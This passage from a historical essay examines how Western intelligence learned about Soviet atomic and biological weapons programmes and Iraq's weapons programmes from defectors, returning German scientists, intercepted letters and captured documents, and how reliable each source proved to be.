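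The British passed their findings to the Americans, but the findings did not settle the matter. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to Field Marshal John Dill that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but he called the British evidence "indirect and negative". Germany reportedly had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in fission. Groves wanted both points "explained away" before he would disregard the danger.

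This standard was too strict as an assessment of the evidence. The British had looked for things a large project could hardly avoid, such as new industrial plants and absent physicists, so their failure to find them should have counted for a good deal. The standard is easier to defend as a basis for a decision, because Groves could believe that a German bomb was very improbable and still refuse to risk London's safety on that belief. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for the American project, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything its leaders wanted to do.

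Other officials stopped believing in the race sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June, five months before Goudsmit's finding, he was describing the race in the past tense. Groves apparently continued to believe in it until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

### The Germans who went to the Soviet Union

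American and British troops could not seize every German scientist. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer Company had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who had made uranium metal with him. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, word reached London that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel Prize winner who had discovered a method of isotope separation, had flown to Moscow. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history Lowenhaupt wrote for the CIA's classified journal in 1967, describes the long effort to follow them.

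Analysts at first had difficulty identifying the atomic recruits because Soviet officials were hiring Germans and Austrians by the hundred for all kinds of programmes. By the end of 1945, it was clear that well over a hundred technicians had been grouped around a few good scientists for atomic work. Most of the leaders had long public careers, so the analysts could judge what each was capable of, but they did not know where the groups were or what the Soviets had asked them to do.

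Letters home showed where some of the scientists were. In October 1946 Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow. Then four German scientists defected to the West. The Soviets had taken them to the USSR for job interviews and let them return to East Germany. One of them, Adolf Krebs, had been to Elektrostal and met Riehl, whose team was producing uranium metal on an industrial scale. Krebs also reported that Hertz was working on isotope separation at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and that Max Vollmer's group there was working on heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. Relying on a rumour, he wrongly placed a group of reactor specialists under Heinz Pose somewhere beyond the Urals.

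After the Soviets saw their mistake, they told East Germans nothing about the scientists, censored their letters strictly and gave every letter the same return address, a post office box in Moscow.

### Riehl's group and the Bitterfeld calcium

Knowing what Riehl's team had done in the war helped the analysts recognise a clue about materials rather than personnel. Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that in December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, a huge works in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He thought the calcium would slow neutrons, but the analysts had read the technical reports on Riehl's old factory and knew that it had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal.

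The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium metal a month, too much for any ordinary use, and so pure that the works had to distil it. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of a less pure grade for radio tubes. American industry used three to five tons a year outside the atomic programme. Thirty tons would be enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal.

Various sources reported that the calcium, or the plant to make it, was going to Zaporozhe, Leningrad, Magnitogorsk or Kiev. A source with access to the firm's records then supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Riehl was there and uranium ore was arriving from Czechoslovakia, so the analysts accepted that Elektrostal had a uranium factory. A British agent was soon sending monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the West knew as much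 about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did. It knew very little about what happened to the uranium afterwards.

### Finding people from the weather

The United States and Britain could not get spies into the Soviet institutes, so they prepared for the Germans' return. Burr (2018) describes the programme's two parts in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*. Operation Dragon identified the Germans in the Soviet project and tried to learn when they would return. Dragon Return secretly encouraged those who settled in East Germany to defect. The US Army intercepted most of the letters, and British analysts compared them.

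The analysts used gossip to work out which Germans lived near each other, and sorted them into seven groups. For example, seven people who mentioned that a small child had died playing with matches probably lived in the same settlement.

In 1951 British analysts used descriptions of the weather in letters to locate Hans Born's group of biophysicists, who had left Elektrostal in 1948. Censors had let the letter-writers discuss little else. The analysts compared the weather described on a given day with charts for the whole Soviet Union and marked every region that matched. After about a dozen such days, only a stretch of the Urals around Sverdlovsk matched them all.

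A man named Rintelen had also described his journey to join the group. He spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow. On the 12th he reached a large town. The following evening he travelled five hours by train, and a two-hour bus ride brought him to his destination on the 14th. The analysts used railway timetables to rule out every route except the afternoon train from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym, which was near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

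Analysts found Pose's group in a similar way. The group's letters described a place two and a half hours by train from Moscow, with good swimming in a river and a big hospital 15 kilometres away. Obnino station matched that description. In August 1953 a military attaché photographed a tall stack there of the kind a nuclear reactor usually needs, but Pose's group had already moved to Sukhumi.

Both searches were ingenious, but they came after the first Soviet test. So did a discovery about the Soviet scientists themselves, who were the people to follow to learn about the bomb. CIA staff rearranged the 1951 Moscow telephone book by number and street address. At an address that a newspaper had given in 1944 for "Laboratory No. 2", they found several hundred people, many of them renowned nuclear physicists, including Flyorov and the project's scientific head, Kurchatov.

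### What the returnees knew

Soviet officials had always expected that most of the Germans would go home and talk. As a precaution, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, they concentrated the Germans as far as possible in laboratories run by the security police, kept them out of work directly related to nuclear weapons, and moved them to harmless jobs for two years before letting them leave. Lowenhaupt puts this cooling-off period at three years.

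Former prisoners of war returned in large numbers from 1948. Paul Maddrell writes in his Cambridge thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, that their mass interrogation revealed the locations of atomic plants, rocket centres and many other targets. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of his later book, *Spying on Science*, such interrogations, together with spying in East Germany, were the West's most important source on Soviet weapons development until 1956.

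Most of the atomic scientists returned to East Germany in early 1955. Hertz, Vollmer, Pose and several other leaders did not respond to Western approaches, but many of their subordinates did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the proceeds of the Stalin Prize he had won for his work on uranium. Heinz Barwich, who had worked on isotope separation, did not defect until 1964. At a dinner with American nuclear experts in Amsterdam in 1957, he told them that he had agreed with the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, which caused enough tension that they had to change the subject.

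The returnees knew their own work in great detail. Members of Born's group had separated radioactive substances from reactor waste, which guards delivered in steel containers that sometimes leaked. Riehl and others described how Elektrostal made uranium metal. Some had helped develop the porous nickel barriers used to enrich uranium, and knew how much wire mesh the factory wasted in cutting them. CIA analysts also found the Germans' mathematics oddly familiar and traced it to wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project, a connection the Germans themselves did not know about.

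Another group, under Max Steenbeck, had developed a gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. One member, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, later reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia. Lowenhaupt believed that the Soviet Union had not used the centrifuge to enrich uranium. The returnees were weak witnesses on that point, because their isotope work at Sukhumi had mostly ended by 1952 and they could not see what Soviet engineers did next. Soviet managers at Obninsk were also increasingly excluding Pose's theorists from the main work by 1951. Some of the theorists had studied liquid metals for cooling reactors and never learned the results.

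None of the Germans who had worked in the Soviet Union could describe the bomb. According to a CIA report drawn from their testimony, employing them had freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on the most sensitive work, including weapons. Peierls's lecture lists had given him a fair picture of German physics because they covered every university in Germany. The Germans in the Soviet Union, however, had only a small part in the project, which Soviet officials had chosen because they expected them to talk.

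### The forecast and the test

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb changed as follows. The dates come from Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
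| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Burr (2009) found that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but the committee's chairman then read out the date it had thought most likely, mid-1953.

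### Why the people did not give the timetable

The analysts' first mistake was to trust an estimate of uranium ore over the evidence from Bitterfeld. In June 1947 they calculated that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets lacked the ore to run them. By mid-1949 the distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320, and the analysts kept relying on it. They had based it on prewar geological surveys, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals by 1946 and were learning to use very poor ore.

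Tracking the German scientists did not correct this mistake. Krebs had reported that a German mining expert named Patzschke was looking for uranium near Tashkent, so the analysts knew a search was under way. But Patzschke's search reportedly failed, and his movements did not point to the successful mines elsewhere.

They also did not know when the first Soviet reactor had started. The 1947 report assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and applied the American timetable as a worst case. The Americans had taken about two years and seven months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, so the earliest Soviet bomb would come in January 1950. But Kurchatov's reactor had already started on 25 December 1946. Adding the same interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the real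 test.

Such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the analysts were less wrong about the pace of the work than about how far the Soviets had got. The reactor was in Moscow, in the Soviet physicists' own laboratory, and the letters from Sukhumi and Elektrostal contained no sign of it. Lowenhaupt later thought there had been a sign at Bitterfeld. In February 1947 the Soviets had replaced their theoretical purity requirements for calcium with more realistic ones. He attributed the change to what they had learned from running the reactor, although at the time he and his colleagues had attributed it to a smaller experiment.

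Historians disagree about how much usable information the CIA had. Steury finds it incredible that the agency paid so little attention to Bitterfeld, and suggests that analysts trained as scientists distrusted reports from spies. Lowenhaupt, himself one of those analysts, blamed "hubris". Houghton, in *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), argues that the collection of intelligence failed too, because the United States had dismantled much of its wartime organisation and rebuilt it without urgency. In his view, many estimates rested only on American and German experience. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, also concludes that the United States had very little information about Soviet progress. Both criticisms can be true, since the CIA had good evidence of how much uranium metal the Soviets wanted but almost none about the reactor and the weapon.

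Steury also argues that the captured German expertise should have warned the analysts, since Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb, but Alsos had found no evidence of this. The Germans who went east sped up the production of uranium metal and other work, though Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, calls the extent of their role controversial. The Soviets' theft of information from the Manhattan Project was a better reason to expect an early bomb. Burr thinks it saved them a year or two, but the CIA's analysts did not believe that the Soviets had benefited from it. The forecasters of 1949 assumed that the Soviets would be slower than the Americans, and they had far more evidence about the Soviet Union than Compton had about Germany in 1942, when he assumed without evidence that the Germans would be as quick.

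Lowenhaupt claims that the first results of pursuing the German scientists did much to encourage the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The army's chief of staff assigned the job in September 1947, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from a Soviet test. It was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret without the network, but he credits the network to Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and does not mention the Germans.

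## The defectors who exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme, unlike the 1949 nuclear test, left almost no physical evidence that foreign governments could collect. Apart from what an accident in 1979 revealed, they learned its real size from people who had helped to run it. The most important were Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992.

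The programme dated from 1928 but did not break a treaty until the 1970s. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping such weapons. American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site inspection from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021) describes as hidden inside the country's civilian microbiological industry.

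### What Western governments believed before 1989

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. It killed at least 68 people in the city. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

The first report in the West came that October from a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés. The CIA, which had heard from an émigré of 40 to 60 deaths, decided there was too little evidence to blame illegal weapons. Early in 1980 the same newspaper described an explosion and about a thousand deaths. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.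 The figure of a thousand deaths was far too high, but analysts knew from the émigrés' reports where to look in material they already had.

By March 1980 an American intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* shows that the committee treated the Soviet authorities' silence as a clue, because they usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw no adequate evidence that the laboratory was still producing them.

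Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was more sceptical. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors. Analysts thought some later victims had eaten contaminated meat, but nobody had reported the intestinal form of the disease. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, although one foreigner could easily have missed 68 deaths in a large city. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, when his team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19.

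American officials had also damaged their credibility. In the 1980s they accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but later investigations did not support the charge. That probably made it easier for scientists to doubt what the same agencies said about Sverdlovsk.

Western analysts also followed scientific papers, which were even harder to interpret than the accident. A Defense Intelligence Agency report, apparently from the 1980s, correctly concluded that the Soviets were applying new biotechnology to weapons. But Soviet readers of American documents reached a similar conclusion about the United States, which had ended its offensive programme in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals cited Pentagon budget papers as evidence of American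 work on "genetic weapons". A military grant for basic microbiology can look much the same whether its purpose is attack, defence or ordinary medicine.

Few people in the West were watching the Soviet programme closely. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that after the treaty governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost people who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British policy official called the biological threat "nebulous". Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, said in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that there were considerable worries about Soviet compliance in those years, but that "a lot of cold water" fell on them. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who later wrote the main history of the programme, judged that American intelligence on it was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat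 better in the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Vladimir Pasechnik

Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes. He knew his own institute's work in detail and was senior enough to learn a good deal about the rest of the network, but he could say much less about the military side. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow top-level decisions and learned most of what they knew about military plans from talking with military colleagues.

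An unsigned online biography, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, says that Pasechnik became unhappy with the work in the mid-1980s and began planning to defect in 1988, but had never been allowed to travel abroad. He got to France in 1989 and asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Zilinskas dates the defection to March of that year. Late October is much more likely, because Davis, who helped to debrief Pasechnik, and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, both give that month.

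According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories behind a commercial front, with several thousand scientists and technicians. He also reported that the laboratories were developing genetically engineered pathogens. Before he arrived, the strongest evidence had concerned a single military laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* states that the programme was far larger and more lethal than British and American intelligence had estimated.

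British and American officials questioned him for months but could not confirm most of his account from a distance. The best documentary confirmation came much later, from papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff. They include a letter of 15 May 1990 in which Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, gave the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective and partly misleading description of the programme.

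### The protests and the first visits

American President George Bush and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher decided to raise the matter privately. Davis said at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2014 that they wanted to make it easier for the Soviet Union to give up the weapons without public humiliation. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Leitenberg dated the protest to mid-March in his statement to the same hearing, but Zaikov's letter in response, written on 15 May, supports Hoffman's date of 14 May.

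Soviet officials had expected questions ever since Pasechnik left. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the Americans some information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the government's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down the next day. After the protest, Biopreparat helped draft a written denial, and Alibek, then its first deputy director, took it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. According to slides that the University of Maryland (2019) has put online, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

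A few days after the protest, the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed a paper on the subject to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, during a drive to a monastery. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check. In August he used talking points drafted in Zaikov's office that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders or officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze. Gorbachev denied having the weapons, although the Politburo papers show he knew of the programme.

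The pressure led to visits, and in January 1991 a joint British and American team, including Davis, became the first foreigners to inspect Biopreparat sites as suspected weapons facilities. Their hosts lied about what the visitors were seeing, and the team left more suspicious than it had arrived. The public heard little of this because the governments kept the dispute quiet. The Spectator (1993) said in January 1993 that the British press had never before named Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected.

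### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct and that an accident at a military facility had caused the deaths. On 11 April he decreed that Russia would observe the treaty, and on 27 May he admitted in an interview that some of his experts were still hiding the work from him. Leitenberg stresses that the United States forced the public admission. Yeltsin had some reason to discredit his Soviet predecessors, but he also admitted that the violation had continued under his own government, which makes the confession more convincing.

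Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but they kept their posts. Another member of Pasechnik's old institute then defected, and Britain and the United States said the work was still going on. In September 1992 they pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which acknowledged the Soviet violation and promised access to military sites. Alibek did not defect until that autumn, so Pasechnik and this lesser-known colleague influenced the early diplomacy more than he did.

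Visits to non-military sites between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the British and Americans believed, but the military laboratories stayed closed. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, blames a concession made at the first talks in London in 1990, when American diplomats accepted the principle of reciprocal visits. Russia could then ask to visit American sites that it knew the United States would not open, and claim that the Americans were the ones hiding something. The talks ended in 1996. In 2014 outsiders still had no access to the three main military laboratories, and Davis was asking what had become of the weapons strains, the plans for using them and the experimental results.

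None of the defectors could answer those questions, because they had worked on the civilian side. Zilinskas writes that no military officer or official who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. By 2012, when he and Leitenberg published their book, Russia had made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme.

### Ken Alibek

Alibek, a Soviet army colonel then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was much more senior than Pasechnik. He had run one of the largest production plants before moving to Biopreparat's headquarters. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been first deputy director for four years and was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. By his account, Biopreparat made up more than half of the programme. The Independent reports that the CIA debriefed him for a year.

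Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it. The two men had worked at different levels of the same organisation, and their firsthand accounts agreed on its purpose and structure. Davis writes that after Alibek's defection the two governments were certain enough the programme was continuing that they challenged Russia about it as late as 1993. In 1995 Kazakhstan, by then independent, let an American team into the production plant at Stepnogorsk, where they saw the full extent of a site that American officials had only partly known about.

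Some of Alibek's later claims are less secure. The most important is that the Soviet Union had adapted its SS-18 intercontinental missile to carry biological weapons. According to the University of Maryland slides, which present Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research, Alibek did not mention this in his debriefings, American intelligence does not believe that the weapon existed, and work on an SS-18 version began in the 1970s but stalled. Davis, however, wrote in 1999 that missiles with biological warheads were available before 1985, and noted that the SS-18 had been "mentioned in this connection". He had access to secret debriefings, but he does not say where the claim came from. Leitenberg and Zilinskas drew on years of interviews with former Soviet scientists and others, and concluded that nobody ever completed or tested the system. Their version is better supported, and an abandoned project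 could explain why some insiders believed in a finished weapon.

American experts have also challenged Alibek's claim that the Soviets had combined two viruses, and his interpretation of equipment found in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that Alibek concluded in his 1999 memoir that Soviet forces had used a disease against German troops in the Second World War. The Maryland slides call the allegation that this happened at Stalingrad in 1942 "spurious". Alibek began developing weapons about thirty years after the battle, so he was interpreting history and had not seen the events himself.

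Others support Alibek's account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Meselson calculated that the laboratory there, Compound 19, had released at most about a gram of anthrax, an amount compatible with defensive research. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. American intelligence analysts and a veteran of the old American programme also thought Meselson's figure was far too low.

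Alibek's evidence is therefore strongest on Biopreparat's organisation, staff and purpose, which he knew from running it and which other people confirmed. It is weaker on military delivery systems, scientific results outside his direct experience and events before his time. An error about a missile is a good reason to check his other second-hand claims, but not to doubt that Biopreparat was a weapons programme. Pasechnik had reported this three years before Alibek defected, and Yeltsin had also admitted it by then.

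### How many people kept the secret

Estimates of the programme's staff numbers vary more than twofold, partly because they cover different organisations. The Federation of American Scientists gives the lowest, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, gives one of the highest.

| Source | Who is included | Number of people |
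|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Military and civilian laboratories, at the peak | 25,000 to 32,000 |
| Alibek | Biopreparat, around 1992 | About 32,000 |
| Rimmington | Biopreparat | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Congressional Research Service | Biopreparat and four military institutes, at the peak | About 60,000 |
| Davis | Biopreparat at its height, plus Ministry of Defence sites | At least 50,000, plus about 15,000 |
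| Strategic Studies Quarterly | The whole programme | 65,000 |

A total of 60,000 to 65,000 fits most of these figures, including Alibek's statement that his 32,000 employees were more than half. The lowest estimate is so close to his 32,000 that it may describe Biopreparat alone. All the totals include people such as drivers, builders and workshop staff, and peak figures overstate how many worked there in an average year.

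Far fewer people knew enough to expose the programme. The Congressional Research Service, using a 1999 study by Amy Smithson, puts the number of scientists with knowledge useful for weapons at about 9,000. At Vector, a large virus research institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know officially that the work was offensive. If that proportion had held across a programme of 60,000, only about 430 people would have had official knowledge, though the proportion may well have been different at production plants and military laboratories. More people surely knew unofficially. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for.

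How long the secret lasted also depends on when the count starts. Pasechnik defected almost 18 years after the leadership approved the expansion, 15 or 16 years after the founding of Biopreparat in 1973 or 1974, and about 14 and a half years after the treaty came into force. The choice of start date greatly affects any estimate of how often insiders talk.

### Why so few of them talked

Biopreparat gave its staff different cover stories, which officials called legends. The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, and Davis estimates that about 15% of the activity really was civilian. Employees who needed to know more heard the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with "F clearance", the highest level, officially learned that the purpose was offensive. Someone who leaked the closed legend would have described a defensive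 programme, which the treaty allows.

Each institute also had two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, which controlled documents and all communications. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. Even Politburo papers called the subject "special problems", and the slides list only four leaders, including Gorbachev, who "know everything".

Many employees may not have known they had anything illegal to report. Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced that the treaty had come into force but did not print the provisions that say what it bans. Scientists at military institutes knew of the treaty, but their superiors told them the Americans were breaking it. The former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all had to attend KGB briefings where they were told the same thing. Some found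 the briefings crude, but an employee who believed them would have seen the work as a patriotic duty. The programme also attracted new graduates with generous rewards.

The civilian cover weakened the other personnel signals as well. In 1974 the Soviet government issued an edict to speed up biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave it an innocent reason to hire many biologists at once. The real civilian projects could also have supplied papers and conference talks, so an analyst who looked for missing publications, as Flyorov had in 1942, might have found institutes that still seemed active. Foreigners could not easily visit the sites to check, because Sverdlovsk was a closed city, Stepnogorsk was remote and the main test site was on an island in the Aral Sea.

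Limits on foreign travel may have prevented more defections than ignorance or loyalty did. Pasechnik had understood the purpose of his work and wanted to leave for at least a year, but he could not until the authorities let him go abroad. Alibek had known even more for longer, and left only after the Soviet state collapsed.

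## Iraq: defectors who were right and defectors who were wrong

Between 1991 and 2003, Iraqi defectors exposed a real nuclear weapons programme and described germ weapons laboratories that did not exist. Outsiders could eventually check these accounts more fully than those of Pasechnik and Alibek, because United Nations inspectors searched Iraq in the 1990s and an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched it again after the 2003 invasion.

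### The engineer who described the calutrons

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, American intelligence judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had found no coordinated programme. The source is the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain later intelligence failures over Iraq.

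Most experts assumed Iraq would enrich uranium with centrifuges. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), they had discounted the calutron, an American machine of the 1940s, as slow and inefficient. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so a collector in the right place catches mostly uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States stopped using them for weapons because they were costly and needed so much electricity.

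In May 1991 an Iraqi reportedly drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum. *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) called him a senior nuclear scientist. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991) instead describes a young electrical engineer, trained abroad, who had gone back to Iraq in May 1990 to get his family out. The authorities had then pressed him into the secret programme. He was not a calutron specialist, but he knew many of the sites.

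UN inspectors had already seen some of the evidence without understanding it. In mid-May the first team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which Iraq said was a transformer factory. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the huge electricity supply and the many identical distribution cabinets did not fit a transformer factory. Once information about the calutrons arrived, experts from the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the team's photographs of the buildings. Satellite pictures also showed that, as soon as the inspectors left, Iraqis had dug up discs, which were calutron magnets, near the main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha.

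The second team chased the magnets around the country. Guards kept the inspectors out of one barracks for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a camp near Fallujah. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed calutron parts on the trucks until Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted it had been working on three methods of enrichment, including calutrons.

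The engineer was right that Iraq had done pilot work at Tuwaitha and planned to use Tarmiya for large-scale production. According to press reports, he also claimed that Iraq had already made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors' best estimate was at most 3 kilograms, and that assumed two years of continuous running. An American official told Albright and Hibbs that the defector had "no first-hand knowledge" of the output, and compared him to a car worker who fits one part and then states the car's top speed. Like Alibek, he was most reliable about places and work he had seen himself.

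At least one outsider says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons (Gsponer 2001, *Iraq's calutrons*). He did not write a report on it until 1995, however, so his account is weak evidence that analysts could have worked this out before the war.

### The payrolls in the car park

Some American officials were unhappy that news of the engineer's defection had leaked. They feared that Iraq would watch its remaining nuclear scientists closely and make them harder to contact. But by late September at least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the programme had fled since the war, according to a Pentagon official quoted in the New York Times. He said a tip from one of them had led inspectors to the room in a Baghdad office building where Iraq kept its nuclear documents.

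The inspectors seized the papers and refused to return them, so Iraqi forces surrounded the team in the building's car park from 24 to 28 September. One document was a progress report on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear core. Thorne writes that the organisation charts and payrolls among the papers showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1991).

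Iraqi administrators had compiled the payrolls to run their own organisation, so a wish for asylum could not have biased them, as it might a defector's account. They also listed people whom no single defector would have met. Before the documents got out, experts put the programme's staff at 10,000 or more. Kay, who had led the team in the car park, later estimated with Davis in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it had 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

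American analysts had missed a programme that employed thousands of people, and the WMD Commission found that their embarrassment at the discovery influenced their assessments of Iraq for years. After underestimating the country once, they were much more willing to believe that it was hiding something.

### What Hussein Kamel revealed, and what Iraq revealed because he left

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995. People later credited him with revealing much information that came from elsewhere.

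Part of Iraq's germ warfare programme was known before Hussein Kamel defected. Early in 1995 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's germ, chemical and missile programmes, confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than civilian industry could use. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made germ warfare agents in bulk but denied having put them into weapons.

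Much more came from the Iraqi government after Kamel defected. The BBC describes panic-stricken officials trying to anticipate what he was telling the inspectors. Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents before the Gulf War. It also handed over hundreds of thousands of pages on its nuclear programme, as an IAEA report to the United Nations (1995) records. Iraq said that Kamel and others had kept this material without the government's knowledge, an explanation that a presidential adviser repeated in Al-Saadi's *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues* (1998). Kamel treated the story that he had hidden documents on his farm as a joke.

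On 22 August, two senior UNSCOM officials and one from the IAEA questioned Kamel himself in Amman for about three hours. They already knew a good deal, and UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows them supplying some of the answers. When Kamel said that there had been very few germ warheads for missiles, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, suggested "25?" and Kamel said yes. The exchange added little to what Iraq had already admitted.

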